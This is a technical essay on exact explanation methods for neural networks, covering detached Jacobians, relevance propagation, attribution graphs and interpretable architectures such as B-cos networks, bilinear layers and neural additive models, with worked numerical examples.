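In software, a "detach" instruction leaves a quantity's value unchanged but makes differentiation treat it as a constant. Differentiating the model with these instructions in place gives the detached Jacobian, which contains one matrix Jᵢ for each input token. If xᵢ is the vector that represents token i, the model's final hidden vector is

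y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + Jₖxₖ.

The two-token attention step from the previous section shows the calculation. Let the tokens be a = 1 and b = 2, with all weights equal to 1. When computing the output for b, the scores are ab = 2 for a and b² = 4 for b itself, so the attention weights are 0.119 and 0.881, and the output is 0.119 × 1 + 0.881 × 2 = 1.881. The detached Jacobian consists of these two attention weights.

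The ordinary Jacobian also includes how the attention weights change when a token changes. Here it is (−0.091, 1.196), and multiplying it by the inputs gives 2.301 instead of 1.881. The mismatch is even clearer for normalisation. Doubling x leaves x/r unchanged, so the ordinary Jacobian of this step multiplied by x is zero, whatever the output.

*A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) names the two parts of attention's ordinary Jacobian. The *transport* part comes from changes in the information attention carries, and the *gating* part from changes in the attention weights. The detached Jacobian keeps only the transport part. For token a, that part is 0.119, and the omitted gating part is −0.210.

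### What Golden found

Golden tested the method on Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, and also demonstrated it on Phi 4, OLMo 2 and other models. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the detached Jacobian of Qwen 3 14B reproduced the final hidden vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic, while the ordinary Jacobian's reconstruction was far off. The algebra guarantees this agreement, so the test confirms that the code is correct and rounding errors stay small, but it is not evidence that the explanation is good.

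For Llama 3.2 3B, each token's vector has 3,072 entries, so each matrix has about 9.4 million. Computing the matrices for an eight-token prompt took about 10 seconds and produced 75 million numbers. That is too many to read, so Golden used the singular value decomposition and translated each singular vector into words by finding the tokens that match it best. For the bridge prompt, the left singular vectors matched possible next words, such as "most" and "first". The right singular vectors matched words from the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", along with others that had no clear connection to the prompt.

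The same analysis works for the output of each layer. In Qwen 3 14B, the early layers gave unintelligible tokens, and recognisable ideas such as bridges, highways and exits appeared from about layer 25. For the phrase "The broken", a smaller Qwen model gave Chinese words for breakable things, including a vase and a window.

Golden concludes that a few singular vectors are enough to approximate the whole calculation, because the matrices have a very low *stable rank* (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value). Over 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. A low stable rank is not enough to support this conclusion, because each singular vector's contribution also depends on the input. A matrix with singular values 10 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.01, but if the input has a component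 of 0.1 along the first right singular vector and 1 along the second, both contribute equally to the output.

Low rank is at least not an artefact of holding the gates still. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed ordinary Jacobians for three language models on 1,000 text samples. They measured the number of directions in which a disturbance can pass through all the layers, using

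exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the i-th squared singular value in the total. The result was 6.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, out of 4,096 dimensions, and 5.9 for Gemma 4 E4B. For OLMo 3 7B it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards, so training produces most of the compression. Two matrices can both have low rank and still point in different directions, however, so this result does not support the words that Golden read from the detached Jacobian.

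### What happens away from the prompt

The equality holds only at the prompt, and Golden states that the detached Jacobian will be extremely different a short distance away. Even at the prompt, the matrices do not give the model's response to a small change. For Swish at x = 1, the held slope is 0.731 and the true slope is 0.928. In the attention example, the held weight for token a is positive but the true slope is negative, so raising a from 1 to 1.1 lowers the output from 1.881 to 1.872, while the detached map predicts a rise to 1.893.

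Golden replies that small changes matter less for language models, because their inputs are always tokens from a fixed vocabulary and never the points in between. But then the interesting changes are replacements of whole tokens, and the detached map does no better on those. If a changes from 1 to 3, token b attends mostly to it and the output becomes 2.88, while the map predicts 2.12. Deleting a leaves b attending only to itself, which raises the output by 0.119, to 2, even though the detached map gives a's contribution as +0.119.

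### Too many exact maps

Many different explanations can match a model's output at a single input, as the first section showed with three weights. The problem is far worse for matrices. For an eight-token prompt, a linear map for Llama 3.2 3B has 75 million entries, but to reproduce the output they only have to satisfy 3,072 equations.

One exact map requires no knowledge of the network beyond its output. For a single nonzero input vector x and output vector y, the matrix

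y xᵀ / |x|²

maps x to y, because xᵀx = |x|². With several tokens, the matrix for token i is y xᵢᵀ divided by the sum of all the squared lengths. In the attention example this gives the weights 0.376 and 0.752, which also produce 1.881.

This trivial map would also pass the other tests fairly well. Each of its matrices has rank 1. The matrix's left singular vector is the output, which decodes to the model's most likely next words, and its right singular vector is the token's vector, which decodes to a word of the prompt. Readable singular vectors are therefore evidence for the detached Jacobian only where they decode to something that is in neither the prompt nor the output. The Chinese words for breakable things and the singular vectors from the intermediate layers might be examples.

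Requiring the explanation to come from the network's own steps is a natural way to exclude the trivial map. This rules out most alternatives, but some choice remains. Suppose a gated unit computes Swish(x₁) · x₂ at the input (1, 2), where its output is 1.462. Holding Swish(x₁) constant gives 0.731x₂, which attributes the whole output to x₂. Holding x₂ and the sigmoid inside Swish constant gives 1.462x₁, which attributes it all to x₁. Both formulas come from the network's own calculation, and any weighted average of them is also exact. Golden follows convention in holding the gate constant, but exactness gives no reason to prefer that choice.

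Interventions provide a stronger test because an explanation must then predict more than one output. The detached Jacobian predicts one kind of intervention exactly. If researchers change the token vectors but hold every gate, attention weight and normalisation factor at its recorded value, the altered network is linear for all inputs, and the detached Jacobian is the only matrix that describes it. In the attention example, changing a from 1 to 3 with the weights held gives 2.12, which the detached map predicts correctly, while the trivial map incorrectly predicts 2.63. But this experiment concerns a modified network. Predicting what the real model would do after a change of wording requires letting the gates and attention weights respond.

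Golden also used a detached Jacobian to steer Llama 3.1 8B. He computed it at an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate", applied it to the token vectors of another prompt, and mixed the result into that layer's activations. Asked to continue a sentence about visiting Arizona, the model then wrote about hiking the "Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon. Golden takes such examples as validation that the matrices capture meaning. However, the trivial map for "The Golden Gate" would also add a multiple of that phrase's activation to the new prompt's activations, so it might steer the model in the same direction. Comparing the two maps would be more informative than the steering alone.

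### Relevance propagation

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* makes similar choices but produces one score per input instead of a matrix. It passes the logit to be explained backwards through the layers, dividing it among the units at each step. Its governing principle, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), is conservation, which means the scores in every layer add up to the logit. Bach and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 for image classifiers. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers to measure the relevance of attention heads, but stopped before the input words.

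At an activation function, the *identity rule* passes a unit's whole relevance score from its output to its input, which has the same effect as holding the gate constant. For Swish at x = 1, the slope with the gate held constant times the input is 0.731, which equals the output. The true slope times the input is 0.928, so using it would give the input more relevance than the output had.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, provides rules for attention and normalisation as well. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes an efficient version of it as

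score = input × modified gradient,

where the modifications are changes to the derivatives of individual steps. One backward pass is enough to compute all the scores, so the method is much cheaper than building a detached Jacobian, which needs a derivative for every entry of the output vector.

Conservation is a form of pointwise equality and has the same weakness. For the gated unit above, a rule can assign the full 1.462 to x₂, all of it to x₁, or 0.731 to each, and the total is correct in every case. The scores can also differ from the effect of removing a word, which *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines. In the attention example, a rule that holds the attention weights constant assigns a positive score to token a, even though deleting that token raises the output.

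### Attribution graphs

A matrix or a list of scores connects the prompt directly to the output and omits the steps in between. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced *attribution graphs* in *Circuit Tracing* to show those steps. They trained a *cross-layer transcoder* to substitute for all the feed-forward layers of a language model. It is built from features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature takes its input from one layer and helps reconstruct the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones.

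When the substitute replaced the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. The test set was fairly hard because it included only prompts on which the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence.

To explain one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model*. At every layer and token, they add an *error term* equal to the difference between the true feed-forward output and the reconstruction. They also hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their recorded values. The resulting model exactly matches all the original model's outputs on that prompt.

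This equality holds however poor the features are, because the error term makes up the difference. If a feed-forward layer outputs 5 and the features supply 4.2, the error term is 0.8. If worse features supply only 0.5, the error term is 4.5, and the total is still 5. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, notes that the local model matches the original only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input.

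With attention and normalisation held constant, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, token vectors and error terms. Each contribution is the source's activity times a fixed weight, and it becomes an edge in the graph. Unlike the detached Jacobian, the graph does not hold the feed-forward gates constant. Each feature is inactive below a threshold, so the local model keeps some nonlinearity.

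Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph's three main paths ran from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the output, through features for saying a word's first letter in the right position. The word "National" had almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where the model attended, which the graph cannot show because it treats the attention weights as constants. The detached Jacobian leaves out the same gating effect.

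A full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers remove the less influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about 80% of the explained behaviour. The smaller graph that people read is therefore an approximation, even though the full graph adds up exactly.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the local replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original. They test this by strengthening or weakening a feature in the original model and checking whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. The results generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for building these graphs, also supports these experiments.

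### How much of a graph is error?

Because the error terms guarantee the equality, researchers evaluate attribution graphs by how little the graphs depend on those terms. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measures this with two scores. The *completeness score* is the average share of a node's incoming influence that does not come from error terms, with more weight on nodes that affect the output strongly. The *replacement score* is the share of the prompt's influence on the output that does not pass through any error terms.

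On 100 prompts, the transcoder proposed in that paper had a completeness score of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617. Two alternatives scored about 0.89 and 0.58. The gap between completeness and replacement scores is unsurprising because a path has many steps. If 90% of the influence avoided error terms at each of five steps, only 59% would avoid them along the whole path. Even in the best of these graphs, about 38% of the influence passes through error terms, which no one can interpret.

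*CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports higher scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and about 0.8 for Llama 3.2 1B. The models and prompts differ, so the scores do not show that its transcoders are better.

The error terms can also matter more than their size suggests. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes another set of feature circuits in which removing the error terms severely disrupted the model.

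Both scores measure the graph with its error terms in place. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues for a harder test, in which the model runs on the features without any error terms. It compares the substitute's predicted probabilities and most likely next token with the original's, on the grounds that a substitute should explain behaviour by itself and respond to perturbations as the original does. An error term computed for one prompt can't help with either requirement, because it records what the features missed on that prompt and can't be used to predict what they will miss on the next.

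## Can a network be designed so that exact explanations are easy to get?

The methods described so far explain a trained network without changing it. Another approach is to choose the architecture, or alter a trained network, so that a certain kind of exact explanation follows from the structure. This usually reduces accuracy, requires extra training or limits what the network can compute.

### Networks without biases

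In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, used this property to compute integrated gradients from a single gradient, with zero as the baseline. If F is one logit, then for every α > 0:

F(αx) = αF(x)

∂F/∂xᵢ (αx) = ∂F/∂xᵢ (x)

xᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (αx) dα = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ (x)

Differentiating the first line with respect to xᵢ and dividing by α gives the second. The gradient is therefore constant on the path from zero to x, so the integral equals the gradient at x. Every linear region is a cone with its tip at zero, so the path never crosses a boundary between regions.

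Without its biases, the two-input network from the earlier sections becomes y = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂). At (1, 0.5) the local formula is x₁ − 3x₂, so the scores are 1 and −1.5, which add up to the output of −0.5. For ordinary convolutional networks, ExactLine needed thousands of gradients per image to find exact integrated gradients.

Dividing a score by the feature's value gives the local slope, so these scores also show how the output responds to a small change in that feature. The earlier example of two models with equal scores and opposite responses is possible only with a bias term.

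Hesse and colleagues trained three ImageNet classifiers with and without bias terms. Removing the biases lowered top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose label is among the network's five best guesses, from 79.21% to 78.54% for AlexNet, from 90.44% to 90.25% for VGG16 and from 92.56% to 91.12% for ResNet-50. Input times gradient differed from integrated gradients by 79% to 98% on average in the networks with biases. The difference was at most 1.2% in the networks without them, and it came from the numerical integration used to compute integrated gradients for the comparison.

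One gradient takes so little compute that developers can calculate it at every training step and penalise unwanted attributions. On medical survey data, a sampling method needed about 32 reference inputs per step to match the bias-free networks. With that many references, training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet would take about 130 times as long.

A bias-free network must return zero for a zero input. A feature whose value is zero always receives a score of zero, even if changing it would alter the prediction, and the user can't choose another baseline to avoid this.

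### B-cos networks

An exact linear formula for an image classifier often looks like noise when displayed as a picture. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed the units so that training produces formulas that resemble the objects in the image. Each unit replaces the usual weighted sum w · x with

|cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × (w · x),

where w has length 1 and cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. Setting B = 1 gives the usual sum. With B = 2, an input of length 1 at 60° to the weights produces 0.25 instead of 0.5, while an input parallel to them still produces 1.

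The output cannot exceed the length of the input, and it reaches that limit only if the weights point in the same direction as the input. Training that raises the logit of the correct class therefore turns the weights towards patterns typical of that class.

To explain a prediction, Böhle and colleagues hold the cosine factors at their current values. Each layer is then linear, and the whole network reduces to one matrix W(x), with output W(x)x. This equality is pointwise, like that of the detached Jacobian, which is obtained in the same way, and the explanation is no more unique. Consider a single unit with weights (1, 0) and B = 2 at the input (1, 1), where the output is 0.707. With the cosine factor held fixed, the formula is 0.707x₁. The true gradient is (1.061, −0.354), because raising x₂ turns the input away from the weights. The output of a B-cos network without biases scales in proportion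 to its input, so gradient times input also sums to 0.707. Both explanations are exact, but the contribution of x₂ is 0 in the first and −0.354 in the second.

The argument for W(x) is therefore experimental. Böhle and colleagues arranged images of different classes in three-by-three grids and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the image of that class. W(x) scored close to the maximum, ahead of integrated gradients, LIME and the other methods tested. This shows that the explanation finds the right part of the grid, but not that it predicts how changing that part would affect the output.

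The table gives the share of ImageNet images classified correctly:

| Architecture | Standard | B-cos |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.3% |
| Inception v3 | 77.3% | 75.4% |

The comparison is rough because the standard networks were publicly available models with their own training recipes. With longer training, the B-cos DenseNet also reached 74.4%. The extra calculation made training and use up to 60% slower. On CIFAR-10, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 improved the explanations but lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%.

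Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) converted pretrained networks into B-cos networks in *B-cosification*. An ordinary ReLU network is equivalent to a B-cos network with B = 1 and biases, so they could start from its weights, remove the biases, raise B to 2 and fine-tune. To match the accuracy of B-cos networks trained from scratch, the converted networks needed 4.7 times less training for DenseNet-121 and 9 times less for a small vision transformer. They also converted CLIP, a large model that matches images with text.

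*B-cos LM* (2025) applies the conversion to pretrained language models while fine-tuning them for a task. The converted models performed comparably to conventionally fine-tuned ones, and their explanations did better than those from post-hoc methods in automatic tests and human evaluations. The human evaluations address how readable the explanations are, which a proof that they are exact would not show.

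### Bilinear layers

The gated layers of many language models multiply Swish(g) by u, where g and u are linear functions of the layer's input. A *bilinear layer* omits the Swish, so each hidden unit computes (w · x)(v · x). *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) showed how to analyse such a layer from its weights alone.

Multiplying out the brackets turns every output into a *quadratic form* xᵀQx, a weighted sum of products of two inputs. Since xᵢxⱼ = xⱼxᵢ, Q can be made symmetric by averaging each entry with its mirror image. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … of length 1, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, and

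xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

For a unit that computes x₁x₂, the eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues ½ and −½. The formula becomes

x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4.

This is regional equality with the whole input space as the region, although the formula is quadratic. It also avoids the arbitrary choice of which factor to hold constant, because each quadratic function has only one symmetric matrix Q.

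Dropping the terms with small eigenvalues makes the explanation shorter but no longer exact. If every dropped eigenvalue has absolute value at most c, the error is at most c|x|². Pearce and colleagues suggest that bounds on a layer's output might be provable this way, but their experiments measure accuracy and correlation instead.

In a classifier for MNIST digits with one bilinear layer, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large. The strongest eigenvectors for the digit 5 responded to its top stroke and its lower part. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Without regularisation, some eigenvectors focused on pixels at the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. Without running the network on any image, Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to construct patterns that made it misread digits.

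They also tried a puzzle in which a network labels images by their similarity to a hidden target image or its negative. After they retrained the network with a bilinear layer, a single dominant eigenvector revealed the target.

The evidence from language models is less direct. In a model with 33 million parameters trained on simple stories, one circuit combines a negation such as "not" with a negative word and raises the probability of positive words. An approximation using two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the circuit's output feature. The researchers acknowledge that they picked this example. Across three models with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features when they were active. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on data, so this analysis does not rely on the weights alone.

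Bilinear layers perform almost as well as the usual Swish gates. In small language models trained on the same amount of text, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with Swish gates. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, by gradually lowering β in x · sigmoid(βx) to zero, where the function becomes x/2. After fine-tuning on 400 million tokens, the loss was about 0.05 higher than in a model fine-tuned without the change.

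### Polynomial networks with many layers

Each bilinear layer in a stack doubles the degree of the polynomial, so ten layers produce degree 1,024. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) notes that the number of first-layer eigenvectors needed also grows exponentially with depth. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) avoids writing out the full polynomial by representing the stack as a tree of small linked arrays, a kind of tensor network.

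Attention can also be made polynomial. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, replace the softmax with the product of two sets of query–key scores. For the earlier example with tokens a and b and all weights equal to 1, the output for a becomes

(a²)² · a + (ab)² · b = a⁵ + a²b³.

They use such models to test whether two networks compute the same function. Their measure, *tensor similarity*, compares the polynomials' coefficients, and they prove that it equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. They calculate it layer by layer, without building the full list of coefficients.

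In one experiment, they trained a classifier of house-number digits to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the image. It did so on 96% of images with the diamond, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. To test whether similarity measures could detect the change, they compared saved copies of the network from before and after this training. The average similarity within each group exceeded the similarity between groups by 0.09 when measured from outputs on clean images, and by 0.24 when measured with tensor similarity. Restricting the comparison to the output for "9" raised the gap to 0.43.

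A similarity of exactly 1 is a proof about all inputs, but a similarity of 0.99 does not bound the worst difference. The measure averages over random inputs, so a large difference on a few rare inputs may hardly affect it.

Another theoretical advantage of polynomial networks is that every verification query about them is decidable without any tolerance, by Tarski's theorem on real arithmetic. It is still unknown whether this is true of sigmoid networks. The result still holds for polynomial networks with normalisation, because polynomial equations can express division and square roots. For example, y = x/r can be written as yr = x.

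Decidable queries can still be hard, even for one bilinear layer. For example, a layer can take an input xᵢ between −1 and 1 for each node i of a graph and output the sum of (1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2 over all the edges. The sum is linear in each input separately, so it can be maximised with every input at −1 or 1. It then equals the number of edges between the nodes at −1 and the nodes at 1. Maximising that number is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard, so an exact formula for a layer does not make every property of it easy to prove. Some properties do become easy, such as the largest value of xᵀQx over all inputs of length at most 1, which is the largest eigenvalue of Q, or zero if no eigenvalue is positive.

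*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) describes a way to use polynomials without changing the language model. An autoencoder learns polynomial features of the model's activations, and researchers can read the geometry of these features from the autoencoder's weights. This gives an exact description of the features, but not of the language model.

### Neural additive models

A *neural additive model* gives each feature its own small network and adds up the results:

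f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

This structure makes a smallest sufficient explanation much easier to find. Suppose the model predicts "positive" when the score is at least 0, and the current score is 3.5. Four features, if free to vary, can lower the score by at most 1, 1, 1 and 3. These reductions add up, so freeing the first three leaves a score of at least 0.5, and fixing the fourth feature alone is sufficient. The ordinary deletion algorithm might free the fourth feature first and then have to fix the other three, which gives a minimal explanation but not a smallest one. In a general network the features interact, so sorting them by their separate effects doesn't guarantee a smallest explanation.

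For these models, Bassan and colleagues use a verifier to bound the largest reduction each feature can cause. These queries involve networks with one input and can run in parallel. Each query halves a feature's range of possible values, and the search stops once the ranges no longer overlap and the features can be ranked. With n features, a binary search along the ranking then finds the smallest explanation in about log₂ n queries on the whole model, or about five when n is 30. Ranking can take longer if two features have nearly equal effects, but with ReLU the number of steps is at most proportional to the size of the model's description.

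The table compares average results with those of the deletion algorithm, which tried the least sensitive features first:

| Dataset | Features, smallest | Features, deletion | Time, smallest | Time, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 | 16.3 | 36 s | 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 | 3.8 | 133 s | 408 s |
| FICO HELOC (home-equity loans) | 5.6 | 9.5 | 318 s | 250 s |

The new method was slower on the home-equity data than deletion in an arbitrary order, which took 146 seconds but fixed 15.6 features. Explanations of four to six features are short enough for a person to consider all at once, unlike the pixel sets found for image classifiers.

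People usually interpret additive models by plotting each one-feature function from sampled points. When Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, the search took about 5 to 7 seconds and the explanations were smaller. But a verifier could confirm only 31% of them on the Credit data and 25% on the home-equity data.

This design does not allow interactions between features. For any additive model, f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) = 0, but for the product x₁x₂ this sum is 1. An additive loan model could not learn that a large debt matters only when income is low. The restriction is often acceptable for tabular data, but recognising an object in a photograph depends on combinations of pixels.

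### Networks that output their own explanations

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, train a network to output both a prediction and a score for each input feature. The features whose scores reach a threshold form the proposed sufficient explanation. During training, a second pass keeps those features unchanged and replaces the others. The training objective rewards the network for making the same prediction in both passes and for choosing few features, since otherwise it could always choose all of them.

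Producing an explanation is then fast, but training alone does not prove that the explanation is sufficient, because a replacement not used in training could still change the prediction. A verifier could check a proposed explanation with one query instead of one per feature. If the check succeeded, it would prove the explanation sufficient, but proving it minimal would take further queries.

### Language models with ReLU

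Developers can also replace the activation functions in existing open-weight language models with ReLU. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) describes this for the Falcon family, which uses GELU, and the Llama family, which uses Swish. Short fine-tuning restored the models' performance. The aim was speed, since a program can skip units that output zero.

*Bug or Feature²* (2026) suggests why networks can switch from GELU to ReLU with little loss of accuracy. By the end of training, most units in the GELU models studied received negative inputs, for which GELU outputs values near zero and ReLU outputs exactly zero. Switching MaxViT-Tiny, a vision model, to ReLU and fine-tuning it for one epoch lowered its accuracy from 70.30% to 70.15%.

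With ReLU as the activation function, ordinary feed-forward layers, such as Falcon's, are each piecewise linear in their own input. Each layer then has exact local formulas and flat region boundaries, and a verifier can consider the "on" and "off" cases of each unit separately. Llama's feed-forward layers are gated, so with ReLU they compute ReLU(g) · u, where g and u are both linear in the layer's input. This product is quadratic wherever g is positive.

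Both families keep the products in attention and the division in normalisation, so the ReLU pattern alone does not give an exact linear formula for the complete model on any region.

### Which designs have been tested at scale

Researchers have converted language models with billions of parameters to use ReLU, but this makes only individual layers easier to explain. B-cos conversion has been tested on CLIP and pretrained language models, and its guarantee covers one input at a time. Hesse and colleagues tested bias-free versions of standard ImageNet classifiers such as VGG16 and ResNet-50.

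The largest test of bilinear layers is the conversion of TinyLlama, which kept its ordinary attention. The test measured the converted model's loss but not how readable its weights were. The language model that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues analysed as a complete polynomial had only two attention layers. Additive models with proofs have been limited to tabular data.

*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, ranks interpretability among the least developed uses of tensors in language models and says nearly all the work is recent. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that developers will have little reason to adopt polynomial models at scale unless these models perform as well as standard ones. They argue that polynomial models would still be useful for testing interpretability methods, because the models' weights determine the correct answer.
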